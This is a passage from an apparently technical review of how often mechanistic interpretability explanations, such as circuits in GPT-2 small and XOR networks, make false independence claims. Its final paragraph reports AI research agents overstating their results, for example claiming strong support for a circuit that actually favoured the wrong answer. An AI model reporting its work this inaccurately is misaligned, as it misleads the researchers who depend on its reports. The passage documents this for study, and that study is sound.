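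The stronger evidence for modularity therefore comes from Han and colleagues' intervention. They took the top neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other problem in the pair, and measured accuracy on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

| Neurons ablated | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
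|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Mean and zero ablation gave similar results, which supports a real division of labour, especially between language and the rest. The evidence is weaker for social reasoning, where ablating the neurons for one task did fairly little harm to performance even on the other social tasks.

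The results also fit poorly with part of the paper's explanation. Because many of the language neurons are in early layers, Han and colleagues suggest that language circuits first parse the problem and that reasoning circuits then work on the result. If reasoning depends on language in this way, ablating the language neurons should damage it, but the ablation barely did. The neurons that matter most for grammatical choices may not be the ones that parse arithmetic problems, or other components may have taken over, so a separation between top neurons doesn't show whether one ability depends on another.

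*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets a much stricter standard for separate parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and try to use as few of them as possible on each input. They assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, since otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. If C is the set of components that an input x needs, their requirement is

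f(x with C and any subset of the other components) ≈ f(x).

Components count as unneeded only if no combination of them affects the output. Ablating them all at once isn't enough to show this, because their effects can cancel. The requirement also rules out calling two components unneeded when each is a backup copy of the other.

Bushnaq and colleagues cannot test every combination of ablations, especially since their method also allows partial ones, so they train the decomposition against an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. So far they have applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The attention components it found typically span several heads, so parts that are separate in this sense need not match the units a researcher would naturally count.

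The requirement applies to one input at a time, but the claim about whole abilities covers every task in a domain. Testing that claim to the same standard would mean ablating the neurons for many reasoning tasks together, in the most damaging combinations, and checking whether the model can still handle grammar. The reported cross-domain drops come from ablating one task's neurons at a time.

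## How often published explanations fail

Nobody knows how often published explanations of neural networks make false independence claims. A representative estimate would need a population of explanations to sample from, a list of the claims each one makes, and a threshold for how large an effect must be to make an independence claim false. No study appears to combine all three.

The failure rate can depend heavily on how one counts claims. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately. An explanation that keeps 200 of them contains 32,291 independence claims if each omitted edge counts as a claim, but only one if the omitted edges count together. If ten of the omitted edges matter, the failure rate is 0.03% by the first count and 100% by the second. The threshold for deciding that an edge matters is just as important, because almost every omission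 in a real network would fail a threshold of exactly zero.

The closest figure to a failure rate for individual claims comes from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They coded 185 claims and judged 53.5% to be worded more strongly than their method allows (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). For example, patching a head can show that it affects the output on the tested prompts, but not that it is *the* mechanism. An overstated claim can still be true, and Joshi and colleagues say that their figure isn't a finding about reliability.

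### Three tests on six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied the same statistical tests to six circuits from the literature. Two belong to transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit is known. The other four come from trained transformers: the indirect-object circuit, the docstring circuit, an induction circuit and a *greater-than* circuit. The *greater-than* circuit helps GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

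- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full network should each outscore the other about half the time. The null hypothesis is |Pr(circuit scores higher) − ½| < 0.1.
- **Independence.** With the circuit knocked out, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to those of the full network. The null hypothesis is that the two scores are statistically independent across inputs.
- **Minimality.** Every edge in the circuit should matter. The null hypothesis is that removing the edge has a larger effect than removing an edge from a random added path, in more than 90% of comparisons.

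Each null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data don't reject it. (A caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the text and the p-values are clear.)

The independence test uses a kernel statistic, the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC). A kernel converts the gap between two scores into a similarity, which is close to 1 for nearly equal scores and close to 0 for very different ones. In its usual form, for n inputs,

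HSIC = (1/n²) × Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of inputs i and j.

Here Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between the full network's scores on inputs i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the same for the complement, both adjusted so that every row and column averages zero. HSIC is large if inputs with similar scores in the full network also tend to have similar scores in the complement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it can detect curved relationships. To get a p-value, Shi and colleagues shuffled the full network's scores among the inputs many times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a larger HSIC.

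| Circuit | Share of inputs on which the circuit outscored the network | Equivalence | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Scores identical | Pass | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail (0.000) | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

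The main text reports that the docstring circuit passes the minimality test, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from random ones, so it is unclear whether the circuit is minimal. Failing the test wouldn't imply a false independence claim. About half of the greater-than circuit's edges could be removed without making it less faithful.

Three of the four trained circuits failed the independence test, so something outside each of those three carried information related to the network's performance. This refutes the claim that nothing relevant lies outside the circuit, but not the weaker claim that the circuit can do the task alone, because a circuit would also fail the test if the network contained a backup copy of it.

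The test can also wrongly fail a circuit or wrongly pass one. Suppose components outside the indirect-object circuit make GPT-2 favour common names, whichever name is repeated. The full network and the complement would then both score higher when the right name is common, and the circuit would fail even if the complement had no information about the repetition. If the complement instead scored exactly 3 on every input, the circuit would pass because a constant is independent of everything, even though the complement would still be doing the task.

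The equivalence test has a similar weakness. A circuit that always scored 0.001 below the network would fail, but one that scored 10 too high on half the inputs and 10 too low on the rest would pass.

The circuits still have some value, since knocking out any of the four trained circuits did significantly more harm than knocking out the same number of random edges outside it.

### How much the induction circuit's pass is worth

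The dataset for the induction circuit contained only 40 text sequences. A test on such a small sample can easily miss a real dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often theirs does. The HSIC rounded to 0.001 for the induction circuit and also for the indirect-object and docstring circuits, which failed the test. These values aren't strictly comparable between tasks, but they don't suggest that the induction circuit's complement was unusually independent.

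The ablation method differed too. Shi and colleagues used zero ablation for the induction circuit, because its discoverers had, and replaced key words in the prompt for the other three. The induction circuit was the only trained circuit that passed and the only one tested with zero ablation, so we can't tell from the data which of the two differences explains why it passed.

More recent evidence suggests that the choice of ablation method could matter a great deal. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made variants of known circuits by swapping some of their parts for others. They then checked how often a faithfulness score rated the worse of two equally large circuits as better. The worse circuit was the one that agreed less often with the full network's answers on new prompts or, for the greater-than task, completed fewer of them correctly. For variants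 of the greater-than circuit, the score was wrong in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. But zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. When they compared the published indirect-object circuit with its variants, the score was wrong in 33.9% of pairs with mean ablation and only 3.9% with zero ablation.

The problem also affects circuits found by automatic methods. Even with resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. To see how each circuit behaved, Geng and colleagues had to ablate its complement, and they always used resampling for this, which probably makes resampling look better than the alternatives. Their percentages measure how often a score selects the wrong circuit from a pool, not how often a published circuit is wrong.

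Three of the four circuits failed, a rate of 75%, but they were benchmark circuits, not a random sample. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 740 randomly chosen circuits, by the same inequality that gives sample sizes for interchange intervention accuracy. The greater-than circuit tested was also a later simplification of the published one.

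Later papers can make small studies like this sound like general findings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, states that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity, and cites two papers for this, one of them the study by Shi and colleagues.

### Thousands of defensible analyses of one task

Instead of testing several published circuits, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, repeated the search for one circuit under many settings. The subject was again GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. The settings varied along seven axes:

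- the objective that guides the search
- the kind of ablation
- how the corrupted prompts are made
- the evaluation metric
- the threshold that decides the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and the searches used the software library that Miller and colleagues had released. Mahale fixed the grid and the decision rules before running the main experiment. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold, and the other 8,279 did not.

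A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement gave which layers dominated the circuit (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of the results, and the next, "late layers, sparse", for 28.5%. Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2% of the time.

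At least 58.9% of the analyses gave a wrong answer if we read these statements as claims about GPT-2 itself and assume that at most one of them is right. That reading is too harsh because early and late layers may both contribute, in which case two circuits can each describe part of the mechanism. The grid also weights all the analyses equally, which few researchers would do. About 60% of the circuits had either 10 edges or 10,000, and descriptions of the small and large circuits will naturally differ.

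With size held fixed and left out of the statement, the rate of disagreement about layers fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of matching sizes. The searches therefore found something real, but two competent analysts who agreed on a circuit's size would still often place it in different parts of the network.

The circuits behind these statements imply many independence claims, though the statements themselves are not such claims. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges, so each circuit left out nearly all the edges that the other included.

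One objection, based on *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, is that circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. Mahale replies that the circuits didn't get the same prompts right. They agreed 60% of the time on whether a prompt came out right or wrong, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was only 0.015. This reply is only partly convincing, because at the sizes where circuits did worst, they were right about 51% of the time, so many of them hardly did the task. Disagreement among such circuits is weak evidence about whether good explanations disagree.

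The study covers one model and one task. Mahale planned to replicate it on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### When passing explanations contradict each other

In a small enough network, researchers can list every explanation that passes a test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits were perfectly accurate. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also took two formulas for XOR, searched for places where the network might compute them, and found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

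As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of passing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with formulas. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers but didn't bring them close to one.

More than one of these explanations may be right, so their number doesn't show that nearly all of them are false. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or different locations, but such explanations need not contradict each other. In the earlier network with duplicate mechanisms C₁ and C₂, it is true both that everything outside C₁ is irrelevant as long as C₁ works and that everything outside C₂ is irrelevant as long as C₂ works. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by an idle edge.

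But some passing explanations do contradict each other. In another small XOR network, two neurons, P and Q, feed the output of one circuit. P is 0 only if exactly one input is 1, and Q is 0 only if both inputs are 1. One listed explanation is that the output is NOT P, and another is that it is Q AND NOT P.

| Inputs | P | Q | NOT P | Q AND NOT P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
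| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (no input produces this) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The explanation "NOT P" implies that Q has no effect on the output, while "Q AND NOT P" implies that it does. The two explanations agree on every input, but at least one must be false. Setting both P and Q to 0 would refute at least one of them.

Two passing explanations can also both be false. For the same network, Méloux and colleagues list two perfect alignments of the formula "at least one input is 1, and not both are". The first hidden layer has three neurons, labelled F, G and H here. H stands for "not both" in both alignments, but "at least one" is F in one alignment and G in the other.

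A hand-built network computes XOR with three neurons, F, G and H. F and G are each 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. H is 0, 0.6 or 1.5 when zero, one or two inputs are 1. The output is 1 if F + G − H is above 0.8. Under either alignment, every swap of a single variable gives the predicted output. But swapping F and H together fails when the base is (0, 0) and the source is (0, 1). The formula predicts 1, because "at least one" and "not both" are now both true, but the network computes 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and outputs 0. Swapping G and H together fails in the same way. Each alignment leaves out a neuron that affects the output, so each makes a false independence claim.

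The trained network must have the same flaw, whatever its weights. If the alignment that uses G is perfect on single swaps, copying G from (0, 0) into a run on (0, 1) must give 0. This leaves F and H at their values for (0, 1) and G at its value for (0, 0). Swapping F and H from (0, 1) into (0, 0) produces the same state, for which the alignment that uses F predicts 1. Because each alignment scores perfectly on single swaps, the other must fail a joint swap.

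The inference holds for explanations that contradict each other, but researchers have to check each pair for a contradiction, and the number of passing explanations doesn't give a failure rate. Researchers also prefer to publish simple explanations, which may be right more often than a random choice from all those that pass.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a case in which two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results were not directly comparable because their experimental methods differed.

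Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that false discoveries become more likely as the number of candidate explanations grows. They propose random-network controls for every method but call this a very low bar. These controls wouldn't help with the XOR network, because its false explanations describe a network that has learned the task.

### What papers disclose, and whether their code runs

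Two other kinds of audit produce striking percentages that are easy to mistake for error rates.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, searched ten hand-picked papers for the assumptions that a causal conclusion needs, such as that patching a component doesn't activate some other pathway. None of the papers had a section devoted to such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim, without saying what else would have to be true.

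An extension of the audit to 30 papers again found none with a section on assumptions. But the two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and an abstract can't show whether the main text has such a section. The result of 0 out of 30 therefore adds little to the earlier 0 out of 10. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26).

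The audit measures disclosure rather than error, and a paper can list its assumptions and still be wrong. Lin and Liu also say that a sample chosen this way can't show how common the problem is. Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect-object circuit is one of the ten without a dedicated section, yet it reported sets of heads for which the circuit failed the paper's own completeness test. Those results are more useful to anyone relying on the circuit than a general statement that it is assumed to be complete.

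In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) reran research projects using an AI agent that checks whether the code runs, whether the results can be reproduced and whether the conclusions match the evidence. More than 90% of 30 interpretability projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence. Only ten of the projects were by humans, and AI agents produced the other twenty. The standard was also strict, since a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. Many failures were ordinary software problems, such as missing packages or a notebook that wouldn't open.

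A few failures bear on independence claims. One AI agent that tried to replicate the indirect-object circuit concluded that the evidence strongly supported its hypothesis, although its circuit slightly favoured the wrong name (−4.2% of the network's performance). Another agent claimed to have found the circuit behind how a model handles unanswerable questions, but ablating that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation. Reading the reports alone was a poor way to judge the projects. When Bai and colleagues took away their checking agent's access to the code, or its ability to run it, its agreement with human experts fell from above 80% to about 45% on average.
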